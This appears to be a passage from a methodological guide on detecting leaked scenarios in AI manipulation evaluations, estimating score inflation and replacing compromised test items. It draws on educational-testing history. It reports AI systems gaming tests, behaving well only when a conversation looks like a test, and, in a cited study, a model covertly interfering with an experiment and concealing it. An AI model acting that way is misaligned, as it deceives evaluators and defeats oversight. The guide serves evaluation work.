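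A manipulation evaluator can test its detection methods in the same way, by deliberately training copies of an open-weight model on its scenarios, on its own machines. It should vary how much each copy sees. One copy might train on the scenario text alone, another on one successful transcript per scenario, and a third on twenty. If the evaluation measures propensity to manipulate, the transcripts would show refusals instead. The evaluator then runs every detection method on all three copies and on an untouched one. If the methods detect only the copy trained on twenty transcripts, a clean result for a commercial model rules out only a leak of roughly that strength. The score gap between exposed and fresh scenarios will probably be smaller than in the medical study, because a model can recite a memorized treatment, but a memorized transcript may not persuade a target that responds differently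 each time.

### Reading the transcripts

When a model finds the answer during the test, the evidence is often in the transcript. OpenAI faced this problem when it tested deep research, which can browse the web, on hacking exercises whose solutions were online. Each exercise requires the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI identified many runs in which the model had found a crucial step, or the hidden text itself, in a published solution. The table shows the success rate per attempt before and after OpenAI removed those runs.

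| Level of exercise | All runs with browsing | After removing contaminated runs |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The remaining success rates were within the margin of error of the same model's rates without browsing. OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent benefit of browsing came from contamination.

The comparison without browsing is important because removing runs can bias the corrected rate. If the model looks for a published solution mainly when it is stuck, the removed runs are the ones it would otherwise have failed, and the corrected rate will be too high. If solutions are easier to find for easy exercises, the corrected rate may be too low. Switching browsing off avoids both problems but also prevents legitimate research. Browsing improved deep research's score even on virology questions that had never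 been online, because the model found useful background information.

Some transcripts are hard to classify. OpenAI describes runs in which the model came across part of a solution without looking for it, and others in which it looked for a solution but found one to a different exercise, which should not count. Similar cases will arise in manipulation tests. Reading MakeMePay's code during the game contaminates a run, but reading a general article on negotiation does not. Two reviewers should classify the runs independently without knowing which ones succeeded, because reviewers more readily see cheating in a successful run.

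Transcripts reveal much less about what a model learned in training. The model may name the benchmark or repeat an unusual phrase from a published conversation, but it can also recognise a test without saying so, as the experiment with the § sign showed.

### When to flag, investigate and retire a scenario

No single check is reliable, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining them, ideally written before seeing the scores. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (Chen, Lee and Li, 2020) suggests a rule based on the quality of the whole question bank. The rule flags as few questions as possible while keeping the expected share of compromised questions among the remaining ones below a limit. Human reviewers then decide what to do with the flagged questions.

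For example, suppose an evaluator judges that 30 of 40 scenarios each have a 1% chance of being compromised, five have a 5% chance, three have 20% and two have 70%. The expected share of compromised scenarios is 6.4%. If the limit is 2%, the evaluator has to flag the two scenarios at 70%, which lowers the expected share among the rest to 3%, and then the three at 20%, which lowers it to 1.6%. Exam boards can calculate such probabilities from large numbers of responses, but an evaluator will have to estimate them from the log and the checks, so the rule is most useful for deciding how many doubtful scenarios can stay in the bank.

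For individual scenarios, a workable procedure has three steps.

1. Flag a scenario if a model's result differs from the prediction by more than two standard deviations in the direction a leak would cause. Also flag it if the model recalls a private detail or a transcript shows that it looked the scenario up. The statistical threshold will flag about one clean scenario in every form of 40, which is acceptable because a flag leads only to further checks. Four or more flags in one form would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so in that case suspect the whole form.
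2. Investigate by running the scenario again, since some surprising results are luck. Run it on an older model and on another developer's model, try a version with the crucial detail changed, and read transcripts from each. Check the judge and the simulated target too, because a change in either can look like a leak.
3. Retire the scenario for that developer if the difference persists, the comparison models don't share it, and at least one other check points to prior knowledge. Retire it for every developer if the text is public or models from two developers show the same pattern. Verbatim recall of a private detail is enough by itself. If the investigation finds nothing, return the scenario to use and record the result in the log.

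Evaluators should retire scenarios on weaker evidence in propensity tests than in efficacy tests. Keeping a leaked propensity scenario makes a model look safer than it is, while wrongly retiring a good one only means writing another. If the evidence is still unclear after the second step, the evaluator should retire a propensity scenario but may keep an efficacy scenario under observation.

When an evaluator retires scenarios because of a round's results, the report on that round should give the score with and without them, and the next round should use replacements. The evaluator should not report only the score without them, because removing scenarios on which a model did surprisingly well lowers its efficacy score even if nothing has leaked. The error grows with the number removed.

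## Measuring how much of a score gain is inflation

After an evaluator finds that some scenarios leaked, people who rely on the score will want to know how much of the model's latest gain was real. Education researchers have studied this question since the late 1980s, when American schools reported results that seemed implausibly good.

### Every state above average

John Cannell, a physician who ran the citizens' group Friends for Education, asked all 50 US states how their elementary schools had done on commercial achievement tests. Publishers compared scores with a "national norm", the middle score of a sample of pupils who took the test when it was new. In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) reported that no state fell below the norm and 82% of 3,503 school districts were above it. West Virginia's third graders were at the 65th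 percentile, although the state had the third-lowest college entrance scores in the country.

This is arithmetically possible, because the norm group took the test years earlier. Most of the publishers and officials whom Education Week (1987) interviewed said that pupils had genuinely improved. Cannell blamed unrepresentative norm groups and teachers who taught the test questions, which stayed the same for years. Every state that reused its questions reported an improvement that year, but none of the three states that either used several versions of their test or tested different schools each year did. When Washington, D.C. replaced a 17-year-old test with a newer edition, its scores fell 20 percentile points.

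Neither observation is conclusive, because three states is a very small sample and the newer edition in Washington also had more recent norms. To separate real learning from preparation for one test, researchers had to give pupils an audit test, which is a second test of the same subject that their teachers had not prepared them for.

### A school district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, ran such an audit in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986 and then switched to another, "Test B". In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools. By then teachers had had four years to get used to Test B and had no reason to prepare students for Test C.

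The table shows the maths results as grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the score of an average pupil in the spring of third grade and 0.1 is about a month of school.

| Test | Year | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, given by the district | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, given by the district | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, given by the district | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, given by the researchers | 1990 | 3.83 |

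The district's own results dipped and then fully recovered. On the old test, however, the schools were about four months behind their 1986 level. Among pupils who took both tests in 1990, the median maths score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. Reading results were less consistent, and on some measures there was almost no gap between the two tests in 1990.

Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 other pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. These pupils scored within a month of their official results, so low motivation probably doesn't explain the gap.

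The parallel form, which had new questions of the same kind, revealed no inflation, but a different test of the same subject revealed a lot. Teachers had apparently prepared pupils for the kind of question on Test B, not only for particular questions. Similarly, if an AI evaluator renames the funds in a leaked finance scenario and the score doesn't drop, this rules out only that the model depends on the names.

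Kentucky's results in the 1990s were more extreme. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey that schools rarely prepare for, was an unusually fair check on Kentucky's test because state law required the test to follow NAEP's framework. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that fourth-grade reading rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test and not at all on NAEP. Over three years, maths gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

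Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list score inflation among the common side effects of holding schools accountable for their test results. Its cause is disputed. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that high stakes cause inflation, noting that the 1991 study names neither the district nor the tests. The paper blames lax test security instead. Keeping scenarios secret would prevent inflation if lax security were its only cause, but the parallel-form result suggests that secrecy is not enough when new scenarios closely resemble the old ones.

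### The inflation formula

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define score inflation as a rise in scores greater than the improvement in what the test is meant to measure. For a scenario bank, the estimate is

inflation = gain on the exposed set − gain on the audit set

Suppose an older model succeeds on 40% of each set, and its successor succeeds on 75% of the exposed set and 55% of the audit set.

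| Invented data | Older model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed set | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Audit set | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Inflation | | | 20 points |

The real improvement is 15 points, and the other 20 are inflation. By the same reasoning, about three-quarters of Kentucky's maths gain was inflation.

The formula compares gains because the two sets may not be equally hard. If the older model had succeeded on 30% of the audit set and the new one on 45%, the new model's scores on the two sets would differ by 30 points, but the estimate of inflation would still be 20 points.

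The evaluator should run the older model on the audit set only after the new model has finished training, because an earlier run through the developer's servers would expose the audit set while the new model was still in training. Schools can't go back and give a new test to an earlier year's pupils. Koretz and Béguin point out that audit questions written some years into a testing programme can target the shortcuts teachers actually use, but by then it is hard to recover how much inflation had already built up. An AI evaluator can write the audit scenarios late and still get a baseline, as long as the developer still offers the older model unchanged.

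### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that both sets measure the same ability. If a developer improves its model's knowledge of finance and the audit set is mostly about health, the formula counts a real improvement as inflation. *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (Koretz and Hamilton, 2003) warns that even real gains carry over only partly to a test with a different purpose, so the simple comparison is useful only when the gap is very large. Choosing the reserve at random from the same grid as the exposed scenarios largely avoids this problem.

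The standard for confirming gains can also be too lenient. In 2001 an American panel recommended treating any growth on NAEP as confirmation of a state's gains, because the two tests differed in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin criticise this rule, under which NAEP would have confirmed Kentucky's maths gains. If pupils can do percentages only in the format of the state test, the difference in format does not excuse the gap between the gains on the two tests.

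A second assumption is that real improvement raises both scores by the same number of points. Suppose the older model succeeds on 40% of the exposed set and 10% of the audit set, and the new model's real improvement on both sets is one unit of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Its success rates will be about 64% and 23%. The gains are 24 and 13 points, so the formula would give 11 points of inflation when there is none. Calculating the gains in log-odds avoids this error, but doesn't work for a set on which a model always succeeds or always fails.

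An audit set that is harder than the exposed set can make real improvement look like inflation, as Google DeepMind's cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro show. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new ones. Google DeepMind had deliberately made the new challenges harder, with complete attacks instead of single steps, so a model could improve considerably and still score zero. Using them as an audit set could therefore make the whole improvement look like inflation. The opposite problem arises when a model already succeeds on 95% of the exposed set, because inflation can then add at most five points.

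Finally, the audit set must be unexposed. If 10 of the 15 points gained on it also came from a leak, the real improvement is 5 points and the inflation is 30. Practice on similar scenarios has the same effect, as the parallel form of Test B showed. The inflation estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when the audit scenarios come from the same generator as the exposed ones.

Koretz and Béguin suggest two kinds of audit question to catch what a parallel form misses. One covers content that the regular test neglects, and the other covers the same content in a different style. For manipulation, the evaluator could add scenarios that give the model a chance to use a tactic that the published scenarios don't elicit. Other scenarios could keep the tactic but change the style. For example, the target could start the conversation, or success could mean a decision rather than a payment. The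 evaluator should also run the older model on these, since a change of style can make a scenario harder for every model.

Koretz and Béguin also recommend mixing the audit questions into the main test, so that pupils try equally hard on both. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on maths tests already known to have inflated scores. The audit questions worked as expected in many cases. An AI evaluator should likewise mix the audit and main questions in random order, with the same system prompt and reasoning setting for both.

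### Propensity scores that fall too far

In a propensity test, the misleading change is usually a fall in the rate of bad behavior, so the evaluator compares reductions instead of gains. Suppose a model's predecessor used manipulative tactics in 30% of conversations on both sets, and the new model uses them in 5% on the exposed set and 20% on the audit set. The rate fell by 25 points on the exposed set, but only 10 points of that reduction are real. The new model manipulates four times as often on unfamiliar scenarios as on the exposed set.

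Different starting rates can again make drops in percentage points misleading. If safety training halves the rate everywhere, a set that starts at 40% will fall by 20 points and one that starts at 10% will fall by 5. Log-odds or simple ratios are safer here. The near-zero scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval need an audit of this kind, with new requests that the older models also receive.

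An audit set can't correct for a model that behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test, because both rates then fall together and the formula gives an inflation of zero.

### When a leaked tactic is a real ability

Memorising the answer to an exam question doesn't teach a pupil any maths, but a model that has learned a manipulative tactic from a leaked transcript may be able to use it on real people. The tactic would harm them just as much as if the model had learned it elsewhere.

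Koretz distinguishes between kinds of test preparation. Some preparation is better teaching, and pupils improve at the whole subject. In *reallocation*, teachers spend more time on the parts the test covers and less on the rest. Pupils do improve on the tested parts, but their scores exaggerate their knowledge of the whole subject. *Coaching* exploits incidental features of the test. One test-preparation book told pupils to memorise common side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, because exam questions usually had whole-number answers. A pupil can get those questions right without understanding Pythagoras' theorem. Cheating, such as learning the answers in advance, is a separate category.

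Each has a counterpart in manipulation tests, and where the gain should reappear depends on the counterpart. The table applies only when every scenario is new to the model.

| What the model learned | Same domain, same target | Another domain | Another simulated target | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better persuasion in general | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Better persuasion in one domain (reallocation) | Gain | Little or none | Gain | Gain in that domain |
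| A tactic that works on people | Gain where it fits | Gain where it fits | Probably a gain | Gain where it fits |
| A weakness of one simulated target (coaching) | Gain | Probably a gain | Little or none | Little or none |
| The script of one scenario (cheating) | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

Testing with new scenarios but the usual simulated target isolates the effect of a memorised script. Changing the simulated target then reveals tricks that work on only one model. But language models may share weaknesses that people don't have, so only tests with human participants can show that a tactic is dangerous to people. The evaluator should also run the older model in every comparison, because the table reports score gains.

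The evaluator has to decide what the score is for before applying the inflation formula, because the result for a leaked tactic depends on the choice of audit scenarios. MakeMePay's small-request trick will raise the score on any audit scenario that rewards small payments, so the gain will count as real. If the audit scenarios count only the total amount paid, the same trick will look like inflation. A tactic that works on people should count if the score is meant to judge the danger of releasing this model. If the 목적 is to judge whether models are becoming more persuasive in general, one borrowed trick should count for little, and the audit set should include many scenarios where it is useless.

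For a release decision, the evaluator can also describe the leaked tactic in the older model's prompt. Suppose this raises the older model's success rate on new scenarios from 40% to 53%, close to the new model's 55%. Most of the new model's advantage then came from information about the tactic that anyone could have put in the older model's prompt. This is only partly reassuring, because it also means the earlier test underestimated what a well-informed fraudster could do with the older model.

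Making scenarios more relevant to real harm doesn't remove the need for these checks, because a realistic romance-fraud scenario can also leak. Similarly, Koretz (2005) explains in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test closely to the curriculum is not enough to protect it from inflation.

### How much contamination has inflated AI scores

When OpenAI removed deep research's contaminated hacking runs, the agent's success rate fell by 6% of its original value on high-school exercises, 31% on college exercises and 40% on professional ones. An evaluator who assumed the same inflation at every level would have overcorrected the scores on easy exercises and undercorrected those on hard ones.

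Contamination through training can be more severe, as Wu and colleagues showed by deliberately contaminating a medical model, but the effect depends on the model's size and the amount of exposure. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, and all models memorise a text better the more often it appears. The same leak may therefore inflate a large model's score more than a small one's. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, training raised the larger model's score by 12 points more than the smaller one's, but this is not reliable evidence of an effect of size, because the larger model started lower and both finished near the maximum.

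An evaluator can measure how model size and repeated exposure affect inflation on its own scenarios by extending the deliberate contamination it uses to test its detection methods. It could take two open-weight models from the same family, one several times larger than the other, and train copies of each model on the transcripts for one, four or 16 passes. Each copy should train on its own randomly chosen half of the scenarios. The two halves will be equally hard on average, so any score gap between them beyond chance comes from exposure. The results won't give an exact correction for a commercial model, which is probably larger and may have trained on vast amounts of other text after the leaked scenarios.

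### Wide intervals

The formula combines four success rates, and the errors in all four add up. The next table uses the example with 20 points of inflation and assumes 40 scenarios in each set. It also assumes that the standard deviation between scenarios is 20 points for success rates and 15 points for the true gain.

| Runs per scenario for each model | Estimated inflation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
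| 1 | 20 points | −8 to 48 |
| 10 | 20 points | 9 to 31 |
| 100 | 20 points | 13 to 27 |

With one run per scenario, the evaluator can't tell whether there was any inflation. Even with 100 runs, the real improvement could be well above or below 15 points.

This problem is harder in studies with human participants, as the dispute over Gemini 3 Pro shows. Of the 610 participants in Google DeepMind's efficacy study, 421 talked to a model and 189 read flip cards. The company found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model used manipulative tactics more often, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

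FAR.AI disagreed in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The average odds of belief change had roughly doubled between the two models, and some error bars covered almost the whole chart. FAR.AI argued that Gemini 3 Pro was most likely more persuasive, but that the study had too few participants to establish this.

A rough calculation supports the complaint about sample size. If the 421 participants divided evenly between the two models, each model talked to about 210 people. Only those who started out opposed could flip to the model's side. Suppose 80 people per model started out opposed, and 12 flipped with the older model and 21 with the newer one. The odds of flipping are then about twice as high with the newer model, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.9 to 4.4. The newer model could be slightly less persuasive than the older one, or its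 odds of flipping someone could be more than four times as high.

FAR.AI is therefore right that the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models are equally persuasive, but its own conclusion is also too strong. A doubling may be the best estimate from these data, but small samples often produce large differences by chance. The increase in manipulative tactics adds little support, because the later study by Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such tactics did not reliably predict how effective it was. The 610-person study can't distinguish between no change and a large increase.

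Google DeepMind also concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold. That could still be correct, because it depends on whether the upper ends of the intervals are well below the threshold, not on whether the two models differ.

An evaluator can avoid such disputes by deciding before the study how large an increase would matter, and reporting "no important increase" only if the whole interval lies below that limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flipped beliefs from 15% to 26%, the evaluator needs about 200 initially opposed participants per model, or more than 1,000 people in all if the same share start out opposed. Estimating inflation with the same precision takes about four times as many participants, because there are four groups instead of two and each must be twice as large. It is therefore more practical to estimate inflation with simulated targets,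 and to use human participants to check whether a suspicious gain carries over to people.

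## Replacing leaked scenarios and keeping scores comparable

After a leak, an evaluator has to correct its published scores and build a new test that gives comparable results. Exam boards have had to do both, and court records and press reports show how two of them handled three leaks.

### The response in order

An evaluator can suspend a scenario merely on suspicion that it has leaked, because suspension is easy to reverse. The rest of the response to a leak should also begin with the steps that are easiest to reverse.

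1. Establish what leaked, who received it and when. The exposure log usually gives the earliest possible date. If it doesn't, assume the earliest date that fits the evidence.
2. Mark the affected scores. After a public leak, these are the scores of every model that finished training later, and of any model that could search the web during a later test. If only one developer received the scenarios, mark only that developer's models. Leave the marked scores visible and state the reason.
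3. Stop using the scenarios, and make the test software refuse to load them. Keep a copy for estimating inflation.
4. Rerun the affected models on the reserve, together with at least one older model that can't have learned the leaked scenarios.
5. Publish a correction with the old score, the new score and the date of the leak. Contact anyone who used the old score in a release decision or a regulatory filing.
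6. Write replacements, pilot them and link them to the old scale.

Suppose someone posts a form online on 9 June. In the second step, a model released in September should get a mark even if its developer gives its knowledge cutoff as March, because developers continue training a model after they have collected most of its text.

### Three leaks in admissions exams

Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, introduced an adaptive computer version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate school applicants in November 1993. In May 1994, it assured a New York State Senate committee that the exam was secure because it used many pools of questions at once. But ETS used only one pool until October 1994, according to the judge in a later lawsuit (Motz, 1997, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*).

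In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of Kaplan, a test-preparation company, took the exam, and Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions from their memories. Kaplan told ETS that the list covered 70% to 80% of the questions on the exam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). The president of ETS allegedly replied that the questions were old, so Kaplan sent two more employees to take the exam, and they confirmed that the same questions were still in use.

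Within a week of hearing from Kaplan, ETS announced that it would suspend the computer test for the last week of December, a busy time for applicants. It then offered fewer test dates until August 1995, rotated its question pools and sped up work on new ones. It also studied how much a candidate could gain from knowing questions in advance. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports that ETS also delayed its planned switch to a computer-only GRE, although ETS and Kaplan disagreed about whether the leak had caused the delay. Viadero's *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (1998) reports that ETS sued Kaplan for copying the questions and received $150,000 in a settlement.

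Kaplan had shown only that candidates could cheat, but by 2002 there was much better evidence that they were doing so. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that candidates were posting remembered questions on Chinese and Korean websites, and that average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea on a scale from 200 to 800. ETS checked more than 40 countries and found breaches only in China, Taiwan and South Korea.

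ETS returned to paper tests in those places and promised to use each form only once. About 55,000 people a year took the GRE there. They had been able to take it six days a week, but now had two dates in the coming year. ETS announced the change on 6 August, in a notice reprinted in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), but continued the computer test until 1 October. It also acknowledged that graduate schools could not tell which scores had been earned honestly, and the GRE's governing board advised them to weigh scores against grades, essays and references. An AI evaluator is better placed because it can test a suspect model again.

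The breach had lasting effects. ETS spent about four years on a redesign prompted by security concerns, then abandoned it in 2007 because test centres had too few seats. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* puts the cost at $12 million, a figure that SMU Daily Campus attributes to a manager at Kaplan. ETS also mistakenly reused a retired test from 2005 and had to void about 24,000 scores, according to China Economic Review's *Canceled GRE scores disaster for Chinese students*. ETS offered a retest or a refund of about $220, so refunding everyone would have cost over $5 million, much more than a software block on retired scenarios.

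The third case concerns the GMAT, a business school entrance exam owned by the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC). A website called ScoreTop charged $30 a month for access to questions remembered from the exam. In *Graduate Management Admission Council v. Lei Shi* (2008), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found that the site's operator had distributed 494 GMAT questions, most of them already retired. The court awarded GMAC $2.35 million in damages and about $220,000 in legal fees and costs.

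GMAC said it had pulled more than 200 questions from active use. GMAC's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2007) puts the cost of developing one question at about $2,400, so 200 replacements would cost about $480,000. In September 2008, GMAC cancelled 84 scores and notified the schools that had received them, according to GMAC's *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* (2008). Twelve of these candidates had posted live questions, and GMAC barred them for at least three years. The other 72, who had written on the site that they saw its questions in their exam, could retake the test.

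The response was slow, partly because the FBI had asked GMAC in March 2005 not to alert the site's operators, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. GMAC did not sue until June 2007, and the site stayed online for another year. An evaluator who has to keep an investigation secret can still withdraw the leaked scenarios without saying why.

How much ScoreTop's users gained is unclear. GMAC's complaint quotes a user who claimed to have seen 10 to 12 of the site's questions word for word. Three years later, GMAC's chief psychometrician, Rudner, wrote in *GMAT Cheating* that most users gained little or nothing and that the site's owner had invented many of the testimonials. Neither statement is conclusive, because GMAC had reason to stress the harm in court and to play down the benefits of cheating in public.

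### Templates and clones

A close variant, or clone, is the quickest replacement for a leaked scenario. Exam boards can produce clones by automatic item generation, in which specialists write a template and a computer fills in the details. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) teaches one such method. In the standard terms, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, *radicals* are features that change a question's difficulty and *incidentals* are features that should not. Clones share radicals and differ only in incidentals.

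*A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) gives an example from GRE maths. Candidates are told that 1 centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres, and have to say which is greater, the map distance between two cities 2,000 kilometres apart or 60 centimetres. The template allows scales of 30, 60 or 90, distances of 2,000 or 4,000, and metric or imperial units. The computer works out the map distance and rounds it down to a multiple of ten to get the second quantity.

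In a template for a savings scenario, the target's name, town and job might be incidentals. The target's trust in the adviser and any earlier warning about fraud would be radicals, so every clone should keep them the same. The sum of money is harder to classify, because the target may part with $500 much more easily than $5,000.

Clones of maths questions can be nearly equal in difficulty. Bejar and colleagues gave each of 277 volunteers one of three forms built from the same 20 templates. The clones' difficulties correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between forms, and the forms' average difficulty differed by at most 0.13 in log-odds, or about 3 percentage points in success rate. Reviewers had already discarded templates whose clones seemed too uneven.

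Results for medical questions were less reassuring. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, made four versions of a 50-question paper and gave them to 2,218 final-year students at 12 British medical schools. Of the 46 question templates that survived review, 21 produced variants whose success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. On a question about kidney stones, success ranged from 30% to 60%, apparently depending on whether the pain was described as going from "loin to groin", the textbook phrase. The experts who set the pass marks largely missed such differences, and their estimates for that question ranged only from 52% to 60%.

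Some of the variation may have come from differences between the students. Each school took only one version, and the versions had no questions in common, so Westacott and colleagues could not tell whether a version was harder or the students who took it were weaker. Still, manipulation scenarios are probably more like medical cases than maths questions, because a single phrase can change how a target reacts. The evaluator should pilot each clone rather than assume it is as hard as the original.

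In simulations by Bejar and colleagues, clones whose difficulty varied around the original's increased the error in individual scores but did not raise or lower scores overall. However, if an evaluator's replacements are all slightly harder than the originals, every model's score will fall.

A clone also only protects against memorised details, so if a winning strategy has leaked, the evaluator needs a scenario where that strategy fails.

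### Scenarios written by AI

Language models can write scenarios without a fixed template, which gives more variety but less control over difficulty. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that wrote 9,074 school exam questions, each with a requested difficulty. An automated evaluator approved 99.4% of the "easy" multiple-choice questions and 99.1% of the "hard" ones. But no students took them, so the study doesn't show whether the "hard" questions were harder. Researchers who ask a model for a hard manipulation scenario likewise have to pilot it to find out how hard it is.

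Anthropic has released two tools for this kind of work, Petri and Bloom. In Petri, a researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model simulates the users and environment in a long conversation with the tested model. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, writes many scenarios meant to elicit it and measures how often it occurs. Petri is therefore better suited to exploring new kinds of scenario, and Bloom to filling a test form with scenarios about the same behaviour. Bloom can write different scenarios each time it runs, so the evaluator should save one set and test every model on it.

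Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and ran them with Petri, after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on their earlier blackmail tests. In one scenario, the tested model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed its interference in 11. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in two.

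Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and other models might behave as badly if it were refined against them instead. Replacement scenarios can introduce the same bias. If an evaluator rewrites each scenario until this year's model manipulates someone, that model will look worse than last year's even if the two are equally manipulative. Evaluators should refine scenarios on models they don't plan to score.

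### Why a published generator leaks the pattern

The map template shows how a generator's pattern can reveal the answers to future questions. Because the computer always rounds the second quantity down, the first is always greater. Anyone who knows the template can answer every clone without doing the arithmetic. Similarly, if a generator always gives the target a money worry and a deadline, a model that has practised on its scenarios will learn to look for the worry and use the deadline to pressure the target.

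Angulo and colleagues list regenerating scenarios from a published generator as a remedy for distributional contamination, in which a model has learned a test's general pattern. New scenarios expose a model that has only memorised the old ones, but not one trained on the generator's output. Wei and colleagues trained courtroom models that came close to the maximum score on cases the models had never seen.

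An evaluator can still use a public tool with private templates and instructions. The evaluator should also use several models to write the scenarios, because each model is likely to repeat certain patterns, such as the same kind of victim or the same way of opening a conversation.

### Linking the new form to the old one

The new form will probably be somewhat easier or harder than the old one, however carefully the evaluator writes the replacements. Psychometricians correct for this by linking, which uses something common to both forms, called an anchor, to put the scores on one scale. According to Deans Digest, GMAT scores have stayed on the same scale since 1991, although the questions have changed.

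Exams often make scores on two forms comparable by including some of the same questions in both. After a leak, questions from the old form are suspect, so it is safer for an AI evaluator to run the same models on both forms instead. This method works poorly with people because they learn and forget between sittings, but a model stays the same if nobody changes its weights or settings.

Suppose the evaluator has kept three older models and runs them on both forms. The table gives their results in log-odds, with the success rates in brackets.

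| Retained model | Old form | New form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 (50%) | −0.4 (40%) | −0.4 |
| B | 0.5 (62%) | 0.1 (52%) | −0.4 |
| C | 1.0 (73%) | 0.6 (65%) | −0.4 |

All three score 0.4 log-odds lower on the new form, so it is harder by that amount. A new model then succeeds on 60% of the new form, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Adding 0.4 gives 0.81, or a success rate of about 69% on the old form. If the developer's previous model scored an uninflated 65% on the old form, the raw percentages would show a fall of 5 points, but on the old form the new model would score about 4 points higher.

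Real differences will vary more. If they were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average would still be 0.4, but its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. The new model's converted score could then be from 58% to 79%, even before allowing for its own strengths and weaknesses on particular scenarios. With six retained models and the same spread, the range would narrow to between 64% and 73%.

The retained models should also cover a wide range of ability. If the strong models' scores drop much more than the weak models' scores, a single correction won't work for all of them. The evaluator should keep the simulated target and the judge unchanged during linking, because changing either could also affect the score difference.

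### Keeping the right models

The retained models must have finished training before the leak. If model C had learned the leaked scenarios and therefore scored 1.9 on the old form instead of 1.0, the average difference would be 0.7, and the new model's 60% would convert to 75% instead of 69%. Every later score on the new form would carry the same error.

The error is more dangerous in a propensity test. If a retained model has been trained to behave well on the leaked scenarios, its manipulation rate on the old form will be artificially low. The new form will then seem to provoke more manipulation than it really does, and adjusting scores for that apparent difference will make new models look safer than they are.

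Retained models also have to stay available, but developers sometimes withdraw old models before an evaluator has finished a replacement form. Once no suitable model is left, the evaluator can no longer link the new form directly to the old scale. Running a closed model on the replacement scenarios early would avoid this problem, but would also reveal the scenarios to the model's developer. The evaluator should therefore ask developers to keep certain versions available for testing, and store its own copies of several open-weight models. Developers can't withdraw those copies, but the copied models are often weaker than the newest ones, so the evaluator has to assume that the correction also holds for stronger models.

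If no model has scores on both the oldest and newest forms, the evaluator can link them through the forms in between. Errors build up along the chain. If each link has a standard error of 0.12, four links together have a standard error of about 0.24.

### Human studies need a repeated control group

Retained models are not enough when an evaluation uses human participants, because the public changes too. People learn about chatbots, hear new arguments and come to trust AI more or less. Similarly, GMAC recalculates its GMAT percentile tables each year because the people taking the test change, even though the score scale stays the same.

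Suppose a retained model changes the minds of 40% of initially opposed participants on the old form and, two years later, 31% on the new one. The evaluator also gives a control group the same flip cards on the same issue in both rounds, and the share who change their minds falls from 25% to 18%. Both falls are about 0.4 in log-odds, so the most likely explanation is that people have become harder to persuade and the two forms are about equally hard. Without the control group, the model's lower score would have suggested that the new form was harder.

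Flip cards would miss a change that affects only conversations with AI, such as growing suspicion of chatbots. To check for this, the evaluator can rerun the retained model with new participants on a few old scenarios that have not leaked publicly. If the model does as badly on these as on the new form, the participants have probably changed.

The control group needs about 540 initially opposed participants in each round to give the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 18%. The cards never go to a developer, so the evaluator can reuse them for years if they stay out of public view and it recruits new participants each time.

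## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

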